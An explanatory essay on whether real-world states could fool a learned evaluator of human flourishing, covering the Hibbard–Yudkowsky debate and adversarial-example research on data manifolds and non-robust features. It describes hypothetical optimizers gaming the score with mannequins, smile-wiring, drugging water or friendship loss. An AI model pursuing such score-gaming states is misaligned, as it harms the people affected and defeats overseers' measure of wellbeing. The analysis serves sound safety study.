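# Whether physically realizable world states can fool a learned evaluator of human flourishing

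## What would it mean for a real state of the world to fool a judge of human flourishing?

A learned evaluator of human flourishing is a model trained on examples to score how well people are living. The examples might be photographs of faces, recordings of voices or written accounts of whole lives, each labeled by a person. Engineers can use the score to steer another system, which tries actions and keeps those that raise the score. Any process that searches this way is an optimizer, whether a training algorithm, a planning program or an AI more capable than its makers. This works as intended only if people live well in the situations that score highest.

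Adversarial examples put this in doubt. These are inputs chosen to make a learned model misjudge them, and for image classifiers the necessary change is often too small to see. Most demonstrations alter the pixels or text directly. An AI that reshapes the world has less freedom, because it can present only what physics and its own means allow. It is unclear whether it could still fool the model under this restriction. Two writers were arguing about a version of the problem in 2003, about a decade before researchers found adversarial examples in deep neural networks.

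### The dispute over the happiness recognizer

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that intelligent machines should love humans. He distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, since laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He thought it safer to give machines values that guide their learning. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, warning that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

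The objection came in May 2003 on the SL4 mailing list, after Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing power (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) must start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognized happiness. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a euphoric drug would satisfy this definition, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the design would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

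On 30 May 2003 Hibbard replied that a system that grabs at an immediate stimulus has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he wrote, uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. Such a mind would come to equate happiness with a loving family life, enough food and shelter, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation. He compared it to a baby, whose simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich attachment to its mother. He said that he too had a simple value, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never made him think he should replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

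Yudkowsky returned to the case in 2006, in a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He quoted the 2001 article and asked of a superintelligence with such values, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build an expression recognizer more accurate than any human, and that molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

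Yudkowsky first replied that calling an outcome stupid only means that it is far from what the programmers had in mind. In his words, "The AI *is* the code," so it does not review the code as a set of instructions and reject them if the result looks wrong. While the AI is weak, it cannot produce molecular smiley faces, so trainers never get to mark one as a mistake, and by the time it can produce them, it is too late to correct it.

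In his second reply, of 12 June 2006, he separated two abilities that the word "recognize" covers. Discriminating between a smile and a smiley face means detecting that they differ, which any program can do by comparing the two images pixel by pixel. Classifying them means putting each on one side of a line, and nothing in the images determines where the line goes. If the training set marks three smiles as positive and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative, the rules "human smiles" and "human smiles and smiley faces" both fit every label. They give different answers only when a smiley face appears, which happens after training is over.

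In *Magical Categories*, a later essay about the exchange, Yudkowsky counts the ways to classify small images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible ways of sorting them into positive and negative. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining sortings, so an unimaginable number are left after any real training run. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others, picks one of them. Yudkowsky also retells an old story, which may be untrue and which he could not trace to a source, about a network that the US Army trained on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network sorted another 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, because the tank photographs all came from cloudy days.

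The count proves only so much, because real learners do not treat all sortings as equally likely, and a learner that has seen much of the world may well have a bias close to the human one. Hibbard relied on this possibility in his message of 15 June 2006. He argued that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforces its classifications. He had already moved to such a design in 2004, in which the machine keeps relearning what humans and their happiness look like, and the humans it currently recognizes supply the feedback. Yudkowsky thought the change made no difference, because tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" would then replace the smiley faces.

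Hibbard's charge of contradiction is the weaker part of his case, at least when applied to his own 2001 design, because it assumes that the same intelligence predicts the world and assigns the values. In the 2001 article, "relatively simple machines" produce the recognizer, and engineers then wire it into a more complex machine. The complex machine could correctly identify a mannequin as an object while the recognizer still scored it as a happy person. A commenter on *Magical Categories*, whom a later commenter identifies as the AI researcher Shane Legg, rightly argues that a superintelligence would not mistake smiling faces for happy people by accident but could still turn the world into faces if faces were its goal. Hibbard's argument from consensus is stronger. A very capable recognizer that had learned from a broad sample of human judgments might also agree with people about objects that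 nobody has yet labelled. How far that agreement would extend is an empirical question, and neither man had experimental evidence.

### States, observations and scores

The following notation separates things that the exchange tended to conflate. Let *s* be a world state, meaning a complete arrangement of things and people. An evaluator receives only an observation *o(s)*, such as a set of images, a recording or a description, and assigns it a score *V(o(s))*. The true worth *W(s)* is how well the people in *s* are actually living. A designer hopes that *V(o(s))* and *W(s)* rise and fall together, but can check this only on states that people have examined and labelled.

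No instrument measures *W*, and people disagree about it. In an exchange on 8 June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, told Hibbard that a machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell replied that leaving the pleasure centres on *is* long-term life satisfaction. Hibbard wrote back that most people would not recognize it as such, since they look for love, activity, meaningful work and conversation. Someone who holds that only pleasure matters would say that *W* is high in that state and that the evaluator made no mistake. The mannequin example avoids this difficulty because any account of a good life requires somebody to be living it.

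A state is physically realizable if actions within the optimizer's means can bring it about. Molecular smiley faces may violate no law of nature, but a system that can only send messages cannot make them, though one with its own factories perhaps could. The set of realizable states therefore grows with the optimizer's power, which was the point of Yudkowsky's remark that the design would seem to work at first. An evaluator that is sound for one optimizer can be unsound for a stronger one.

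A fooling state is a physically realizable world state with a high *V(o(s))* and a low *W(s)*, where *o(s)* is an accurate observation of *s*. "High" here means at least about as high as the evaluator scores states in which people live well. The people in a fooling state may be badly off, or there may be no people in it. *Magical Categories* gives an example of the first kind, in which a machine that knows perfectly which expressions count as smiles could still wire human faces into permanent ones. The machine would recognize smiles correctly, but using smiles to measure *W* would be a mistake.

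The condition that the observation be accurate excludes falsification. An optimizer might replace the live camera image with a recording, rewrite the survey results before they reach the evaluator, or hang a photograph in front of the lens. The score would go up because *o(s)* no longer accurately represented *s*. The remedies for falsification are secure sensors and records that nobody can alter, but these would not help with a fooling state, in which the cameras work, the records are true, and the evaluator still gives the wrong score.

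Some cases fall between these, because an observation can be accurate and still leave almost everything out. A good enough mannequin and a living person might produce identical photographs. No evaluator could then score them differently, however well trained, and the fault would lie in how little *o* reveals. A second camera, a microphone or a visit the next day would reveal the difference. The evaluator is at fault only where the observation contains evidence that separates the bad state from a good one and the score fails to reflect it. Yudkowsky's smiley faces are an example of the evaluator being at fault, since by his own account any program can distinguish them from human smiles. In practice the boundary depends on the sensors, and a stage set that happens to surround every camera could reasonably fall on either side.

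### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation of why a model with an excellent record on ordinary cases can still have large undiscovered errors. The explanation requires only multiplication and addition.

Take an evaluator that receives 10,000 numbers, *x₁* to *x₁₀,₀₀₀*, which might be the brightness values of a small image. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

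*V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀,₀₀₀x₁₀,₀₀₀*

If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by 0.01, upward where its weight is positive and downward where its weight is negative, then each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. Together, the 10,000 changes raise the score by 1. In the general form that Goodfellow and colleagues give, a change of size ε in each of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*, moves the score by ε*mn*. The total therefore grows with the number of inputs even if the change in each input stays the same size.

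Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The directed change has a hundred times the effect of the random one. Ordinary testing therefore gives little warning, because an evaluator's score can stay steady despite dust, bad light and a shaky camera, and still shift greatly when tiny changes are made in a particular direction.

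Whether a rise of 1 is large depends on how much scores normally vary. If each input varies by about 1, independently of the others, the scores of ordinary scenes also vary by about 1. Shifting each input by one hundredth of its normal variation would then move the score by as much as the scores of ordinary scenes typically differ. This is only a rough guide, because real pixels are not independent.

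Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a model of this simple kind, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They made every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink, choosing whichever change increased the model's error. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still read digits altered by that much.

An input that flips the model's answer is an adversarial example only if the right answer has stayed the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this condition in its definition. Under that definition, a linear model with a linear ground truth has adversarial examples when the input lies further from the true boundary than from the model's boundary. In the notation above, the change must raise *V* and leave *W* where it was. Researchers who work with images usually ensure this by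 keeping the change small, on the reasonable assumption that a picture of a cat with imperceptible noise is still a picture of a cat. A fooling state can involve a large change. Replacing people with mannequins is an enormous one, and the resulting state still counts because *W* is low there.

For deep networks, the arithmetic is more a guide to the effect than an explanation of it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly near an input and found that it does not. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear regions, more than a path in a random direction did. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, reports that researchers have yet to agree on a cause. The gap between directed and random change is better supported than the linear account of it. In *Robustness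 of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a model with *d* inputs, a random change must be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer, provided that the boundary between answers does not curve too sharply. Their measurements on deep image classifiers closely matched this estimate.

The same paper has a result that bears on physical action. Suppose that an attacker cannot set each input separately and can only combine *m* fixed, randomly chosen patterns of change. The attacker then needs a change about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as with full freedom, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and 100 patterns, the attacker loses 99% of the directions but needs a change only about 10 times as large. In the worked example, a change of the same overall size as before would raise the score by about 0.1, compared with 1 with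 full freedom and 0.01 for a single random pattern.

An optimizer in the world is in a roughly similar position. It chooses *s*, and the laws of optics and the placement of the cameras then determine *o(s)*. Moving a lamp changes thousands of pixels at once, and the optimizer can't adjust them one by one. But the theorem assumes random patterns, and the patterns that physical actions produce are not random. They might line up with the evaluator's errors much better or much worse than chance.

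### Four questions

Whether a learned evaluator of flourishing is exposed to this failure depends on four things.

The linear example shows that some inputs get badly wrong scores, but not that a real state of the world could produce them, since a list of 10,000 numbers need not be a picture of anything. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on naturally occurring data but are exposed as fake on other inputs. Naturally occurring data fall in a thin region of the possible inputs, called the data manifold. If the errors all lie outside this region, there may be no real scene that would produce any of them.

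A state that fools the judge may be physically possible but beyond the reach of any optimizer that people are likely to build. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about molecular machinery, which only a very powerful optimizer could build. A reader of *Magical Categories* complained that the smiley faces were among the least plausible examples available, and suggested an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply, which would take far less power.

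Whether an optimizer would find a state that fools the judge depends on how it searches. Random tinkering would hardly ever hit on the one direction in 10,000 dimensions that matters, whereas a search that can compute how the score responds to each input finds it in a single step. Optimizers in the world fall between these extremes. Many can try an action and observe the score, but each trial takes time, and some would alarm the people nearby. Later disputes about AI and learned values concern how a capable AI would search and whether it would aim for such states at all.

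An optimizer may produce fooling states because they score higher than real flourishing for the same resources. Yudkowsky's mannequins are tiny, so an optimizer can make quintillions of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flourishing life scores 1 and takes 1,000 units of resources, while a mannequin scores 0.9 and takes a thousandth of a unit. If the evaluator adds up scores, a million units can yield a total of 1,000 from people or 900 million from mannequins. If it averages them instead, people score higher, 1 to 0.9, unless the optimizer finds an exaggerated mannequin that scores 1.1. Even when real flourishing would score higher for the same resources, a search that improves the score by small steps can reach a fooling state and stay there.

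## Do fooling inputs exist only where real scenes never fall?

According to one widely held explanation, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If that is true and real scenes always lie on the manifold, an optimizer that can only rearrange real scenes cannot produce adversarial examples. Experiments mostly support the explanation when the changes to an image are tiny, but contradict it when they are larger. The assumption about real scenes is weaker, because the manifold reflects what has happened so far, and an optimizer can do things that nobody has done before.

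### Inputs that never vary in training

A photograph of a face may contain tens of thousands of numbers, but faces differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting, age and expression. Natural images therefore vary along only a few of the available dimensions. Training corrects a classifier along those few and does almost nothing to constrain it along the rest.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the consequence. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has two training examples, (−1, 0), labelled bad, and (1, 0), labelled good. It computes the score *x* + 10*y* and outputs "good" when the score is positive. The examples score −1 and 1, so it classifies both correctly. Moving the bad example by 0.11 in the *y* direction raises its score to −1 + 1.1 = 0.1, and the classifier then classifies it as good. Changing the answer by moving the example from (−1, 0) along *x* instead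 would take a shift of more than 1, which is over nine times as far.

The weight of 10 on *y* fits the data as well as any other weight would, though it looks perverse. For each example, gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Here *y* is zero in every example, so its weight stays at its initial value.

Real starting weights are much smaller than 10, but there are many more of them. Suppose each idle input, one that is always zero in training, starts with a weight of 0.5. With one idle input, the bad example must move 2 units to reach the boundary. With 100 idle inputs, a move spread evenly across them needs a total length of only 0.2 units, and with 10,000 it needs 0.02. The manifold's codimension is the number of spare dimensions, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold.

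Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, extended this reasoning to curved manifolds. They counted a classifier as robust only if it gives the right answer everywhere inside a tube of radius ε around the data. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, however few the manifold has. They proved that balls of radius ε around the training points fill a share of the tube that shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. One of their test cases has two flat squares, 20 units on a side, and 450 training points whose balls of radius 1 cover both squares completely. Their formula implies that the same balls fill at most about 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500. A classifier can therefore be right on all of the data and inside every ball, but wrong in almost all of the tube.

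They also trained networks to separate two concentric circles and added more and more inputs that were always zero (spare dimensions), which made the networks steadily easier to fool. With one spare dimension, 88% of the changes that fooled the network pointed within 10 degrees of straight off the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. With 500 spare dimensions the figure was 93%, but this is weaker evidence because nearly every random direction in such a space also points almost straight off the circle. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same altered inputs almost perfectly, so spare dimensions alone are not enough to cause the problem.

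### How much of the error lies off the manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an explanation of how training produces this shape. They illustrate the data as red and blue clusters on a flat sheet floating halfway up a box. In the small network they trained on such data, the boundary between the classes lay almost parallel to the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than standing upright like walls between the clusters. The boundary first moved quickly toward the sheet, which they call "clinging", and then adjusted more slowly, which they call "dimpling". An attacker can therefore change the network's answer by moving an input a short distance up or down. This would explain why fooling changes usually look like noise rather than like the class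 that the network mistakes the image for.

They could watch this happen only in two and three dimensions, so for larger networks they relied on indirect measurements. They approximated the manifold of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They then split each fooling change into a part along the manifold and a part off it, and measured how much the first part contributed to the change in the network's output. In a separate experiment, they restricted the attack to steps along the manifold and measured how much further it had to move the image to fool the network.

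| Images | Input dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Manifold's share of dimensions | Share of effect from the on-manifold part | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to a free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 16 | 2.0% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 2.4% | 2% | 5.7 times |

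The small contribution of the on-manifold part does not by itself show that networks have learned to be sensitive in off-manifold directions specifically. The manifold accounts for only a small share of the dimensions, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it accounts for about the same share of the effect. Shamir and colleagues compared their fooling changes with random directions, and CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the changes pointed off the manifold more than chance would predict.

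The distances fit the same interpretation. With *m* as the number of dimensions of each manifold, the √(*d*/*m*) estimate of Fawzi and colleagues gives 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5, while the measured values are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. An attacker restricted to the manifold still succeeds, but it needs a larger change. That change is about as large as it would need in any other region with so few dimensions, and rather smaller on MNIST.

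Some of those successes may not be mistakes by the classifier. One on-manifold attack turned an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, and if such a change goes far enough, "bird" becomes the right answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) had excluded such cases by requiring that the original label remain the most probable one under the true data distribution.

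They also built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. When they attacked the pixels freely, the nearest point on the manifold to the altered image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost directly away from the manifold. They then changed the program's settings instead of the pixels, so that every result was another legitimate letter. Mistakes were considerably harder to find this way, but some existed. On a dataset of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold, one such attack removed the tail of an 8.

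Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the classifiers became more accurate on new images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but free attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often as before. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the ordinary mistakes a model makes on new data of a familiar kind. The link between accuracy and the success of on-manifold attacks was clear for letters and digits but looser for pictures of clothing, where their approximation of the manifold was poorer.

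This would be reassuring about an evaluator of real scenes, since ordinary mistakes become rarer with more training examples. But accuracy on new images measures how often the evaluator misjudges a randomly drawn image. An optimizer doesn't draw images at random, so how far it must search to reach a mistake also matters.

### Errors on the data distribution itself

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data whose manifold is known exactly. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere a point was on. The codimension is only 1, so the data lack the many off-manifold directions that the off-manifold account relies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points.

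They then searched for errors while keeping each point on its own sphere, so every candidate was a legitimate data point with an unchanged label. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Errors too rare to appear in 20 million random tests were therefore close to almost every point. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, which does not prove there were none.

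Part of the explanation is geometric and applies to any model. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Suppose that a model's errors cover 1% of the surface and that they are as far out of the way as possible, in a cap around the north pole. To cover even 1%, the cap must reach down nearly to the equator, where most of the points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound of this kind on the average distance from a point to the nearest error. It is approximately

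*distance* ≤ *z* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and *z* is the number of standard deviations beyond which a bell curve has a tail as large as the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, *z* is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. To double it, the error rate must fall to roughly two in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the measured distances were all close to the limit.

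A classifier can also be extremely accurate here while ignoring much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 dimensions, it could ignore 62% of them and still have an error rate of about 10^−14. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* describes how to attack such a classifier without leaving the sphere.

The attack in that 2019 paper shrinks the coordinates that the classifier reads and stretches the ones it ignores, keeping the point's total length the same. For example, a classifier might read only half of the coordinates. That half has length 0.92 for a typical point on the outer sphere and 0.71 for a typical point on the inner sphere, so the classifier might put its threshold at 0.81. If the attack shrinks that half of an outer point from 0.92 to 0.80 and stretches the other half from 0.92 to about 1.02, the point is still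 1.3 from the centre, but the classifier now puts it on the inner sphere.

The spheres do not prove that such errors are inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could calculate its errors exactly. With 50 million training points, it learned the task perfectly. With one million, it passed every random test, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and errors remained on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method, which links nearby points, gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. The geometric limit also does not explain the errors that networks make on real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59. An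 ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3, about five times closer than necessary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, and that adversarial examples occur even when a model classifies the whole manifold correctly. Both points are fair, but real data are usually under-sampled. Their grid needs a couple of hundred points to cover a square 20 units on a side. By the same formula, data that vary over the same range in 20 independent ways would need about 10^33 points. Human lives surely vary in more than 20 ways, so any collection of labelled lives will be sparse, and the sphere experiment is a closer model for an evaluator of flourishing than theirs.

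Some evidence suggests that classifiers have the same weakness on photographs. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, attacked image classifiers through a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Altering the list instead of the pixels keeps the resulting image near the manifold. The most striking results came from classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled inputs constructed to fool the model to the training set. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier kept 50.18% accuracy under a standard pixel attack but only 8.51% under the generative one. On ImageNet, the figures were 38.88% and 7.23%.

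For classifiers with ordinary training, the comparison is less clear. The generative attack was slightly stronger on CIFAR-10, but the pixel attack was stronger on MNIST and ImageNet, although Xiao and colleagues claim in their abstract that on-manifold attacks have a general advantage. They limited the change in the list of numbers, not in the image, so the image could change a great deal, and they relied on the generative model to preserve its class. This makes the comparison with pixel attacks uneven but more relevant to a physical optimizer, which has no reason to keep its changes small. Their results are compatible with those of Shamir and colleagues if on-manifold errors are common but further from the original image than off-manifold errors.

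Removing spare dimensions before training has not made models robust in practice, as Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, which suggests that spare dimensions are not the whole problem. They redefine on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot and off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little. Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier must also use the presence of a beak. Gradient descent learns quickly from features that vary a lot and slowly from those that vary little. Training can therefore stop with a boundary that classifies every example correctly but lies much too close to some of them.

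Haldar and colleagues proved results about these learning speeds for two simple linear models. They also report that networks became considerably more robust with much longer training or with methods that adjust for the different speeds. For a physical optimizer, the definition of "off-manifold" matters as much as the theorems, because it includes features that can physically exist. A beak counts as off-manifold here because it varies little, but someone could glue one onto a model insect.

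### Observed lives, possible states and all inputs

The inputs to an evaluator of flourishing form three nested sets. The smallest contains observed lives, the inputs that the evaluator's training examples represent. The next contains every input that an accurate observation of a physically possible state could produce. The largest contains all possible inputs, including random static and pictures of rooms that could not exist. Training shapes the evaluator's answers on observed lives, but physics confines the optimizer only to the second set. The inference that physical limits keep the optimizer from reaching fooling inputs works only if the first two sets are the same, and the second is much larger.

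An image can lie off the data manifold and still be physically realizable. Stutz and colleagues note that certain background pixels never change in their dataset of handwritten characters, so an image with ink in one of those places has zero probability under the data distribution. That puts it off the manifold in the statistical sense, but anyone with a pen can produce it.

The same holds for the two-number classifier with the score *x* + 10*y*. Suppose *x* measures how cheerful the people in a room look, and *y* is the width of the room measured from left to right minus its width measured from right to left. In any real room *y* is zero, so no optimizer can raise it to 0.11 by changing the room. Now suppose *y* measures how green the lamp is, and was zero in training only because all the rooms had white bulbs. An optimizer can raise *y* to 0.11 by changing the bulb, and the classifier will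 then score a room of miserable people as good. The data, training and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so we can tell whether the error is physically possible only if we know what *y* stands for.

The nesting also gives a rough bound on how much physical restriction hinders an attacker. Any mistake among observed lives is also a mistake among physically possible states, so an optimizer that can produce any physically possible state needs a change no larger than an optimizer confined to the manifold needs. On the figures of Shamir and colleagues, physical restriction would then make the change an attacker needs at most about four to six times larger. This is only suggestive, because an autoencoder's manifold may contain images of impossible scenes and because distance in pixels is a poor measure of how hard an action is to carry out. The bound also fails for a weak optimizer, such as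 one that controls only the lamps, because it can reach only a small part of the physically possible states and perhaps none that fool the evaluator.

Physics removes many fooling directions. A lens spreads the light from each point of a scene over neighbouring pixels, so no scene can produce a pattern in the image finer than the lens can resolve. Many pixel attacks depend on fine, noise-like patterns and lose at least that part of their effect. Sensor noise gives less protection than one might expect. Because it is random, it largely cancels out across many pixels, so a broad, faint pattern can shift the score even when the noise in each pixel is larger than the pattern.

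Other directions in input space are physically impossible because observations of the same world must agree. Two cameras filming the same room must show the same people in compatible positions. A person cannot vanish between frames or be in two houses at once, and a true record of someone's life cannot show them growing younger. Each additional sensor greatly enlarges the set of all possible inputs without changing what can happen in the room. An evaluator may give absurd scores to inputs in which the cameras disagree, but an optimizer that doesn't tamper with the cameras cannot exploit those scores.

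The remaining inputs are those the training examples happened not to include. A green lamp, a drug that nobody had taken when the examples were collected, and a house full of mannequins are all physically possible. So are familiar things in unfamiliar proportions, such as a thousand people smiling in unison all day.

An optimizer may not have to leave the set of observed lives. In the counterpart of the attack on the spheres, an evaluator would weigh income, health and housing but have learned to ignore friendship, although its recordings contain plenty of evidence about it. In ordinary data this might reduce accuracy only slightly, because people who do well otherwise often have friends too. An optimizer could let people's friendships lapse and use the time to raise their incomes. Each person would then have the kind of comfortable, lonely life that many people have already lived, and the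 evaluator would score it as a good one.

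## Are the patterns that fool a classifier real properties of the world?

An evaluator that ignores friendship goes wrong by leaving out evidence. An evaluator could also go wrong by relying on evidence that accompanies good lives but that somebody can produce without the good life. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers are easy to fool for much the same reason. In their account, the faint patterns that an attacker adds to a photograph also occur in ordinary photographs, where they help to predict the label just as ears or a tail do. People cannot see these patterns, but training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

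### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, which they shift and scale so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on ordinary data. The label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

*E*[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

where *E* is the average over ordinary data. In words, *f* tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. The feature is also *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change available:

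*E*[ min over *δ* in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*

Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes, which the researcher has to specify. In the paper's experiments, it contains every change whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) stays under a limit. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label, but permitted changes can reverse that correlation.

Suppose a coarse pattern and a fine pattern both have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. The strength of the coarse pattern typically varies by 1 unit between photographs, and that of the fine pattern by only 0.01. Scaling both to a variance of 1 multiplies the fine pattern by 100. An attacker who can shift either pattern by 0.02 before scaling lowers the usefulness of the coarse one from 0.5 to 0.48, but that of the fine one from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Training for accuracy doesn't favor the coarse pattern,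 because both predict the label equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes of data that each follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The attacker measures a change by its length in pixels, while the classifier in effect measures it against how much the data vary in that direction. The mismatch between these two measures makes the classifier vulnerable. For a fixed total amount of variation, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

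### Two rebuilt training sets

To test the idea on photographs, they first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They took an adversarially trained classifier and recorded its last internal layer, a list of numbers from which it computes its answer, for each training image. They then took a different image at random, adjusted its pixels until the classifier's list matched that of the first image, and gave it the first image's label. Features that the robust classifier did not use therefore came from an unrelated picture and carried little information about the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one.

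| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on ordinary test images | After attacks of length 0.25 | After attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust classifier | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard classifier | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

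An attack of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image of 3,072 numbers, changes each number by less than 1% of the brightness range. Changing only the data was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network, but against the larger attacks that network kept less than a third of the accuracy that adversarial training preserves.

The second training set looks mislabelled to people. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it a wrong class they had chosen, then labelled the image with that class. A photograph that still plainly shows a deer might have the label "dog". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

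When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, against 10% for guessing. When every class was shifted to the next one on the list, so that every deer was labeled a dog, it got 43.7% right. The second result is more surprising, because a network that had learned only from the visible animals would call every deer a dog and get almost everything wrong. On larger photographs in nine groups of animals, the network got 87.9% right with random classes and 64.4% with shifted ones. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also predict the true labels of untouched photographs.

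This would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay, compares the alternative explanation to bugs in hastily written software, which different programs would be unlikely to share. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

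### Features, bugs or both

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the work in August 2019. One concerned the images with random wrong labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a visible feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but an attack that shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label restores a little of it. A new network could learn from this weak correlation, even though the feature is an ordinary, visible one.

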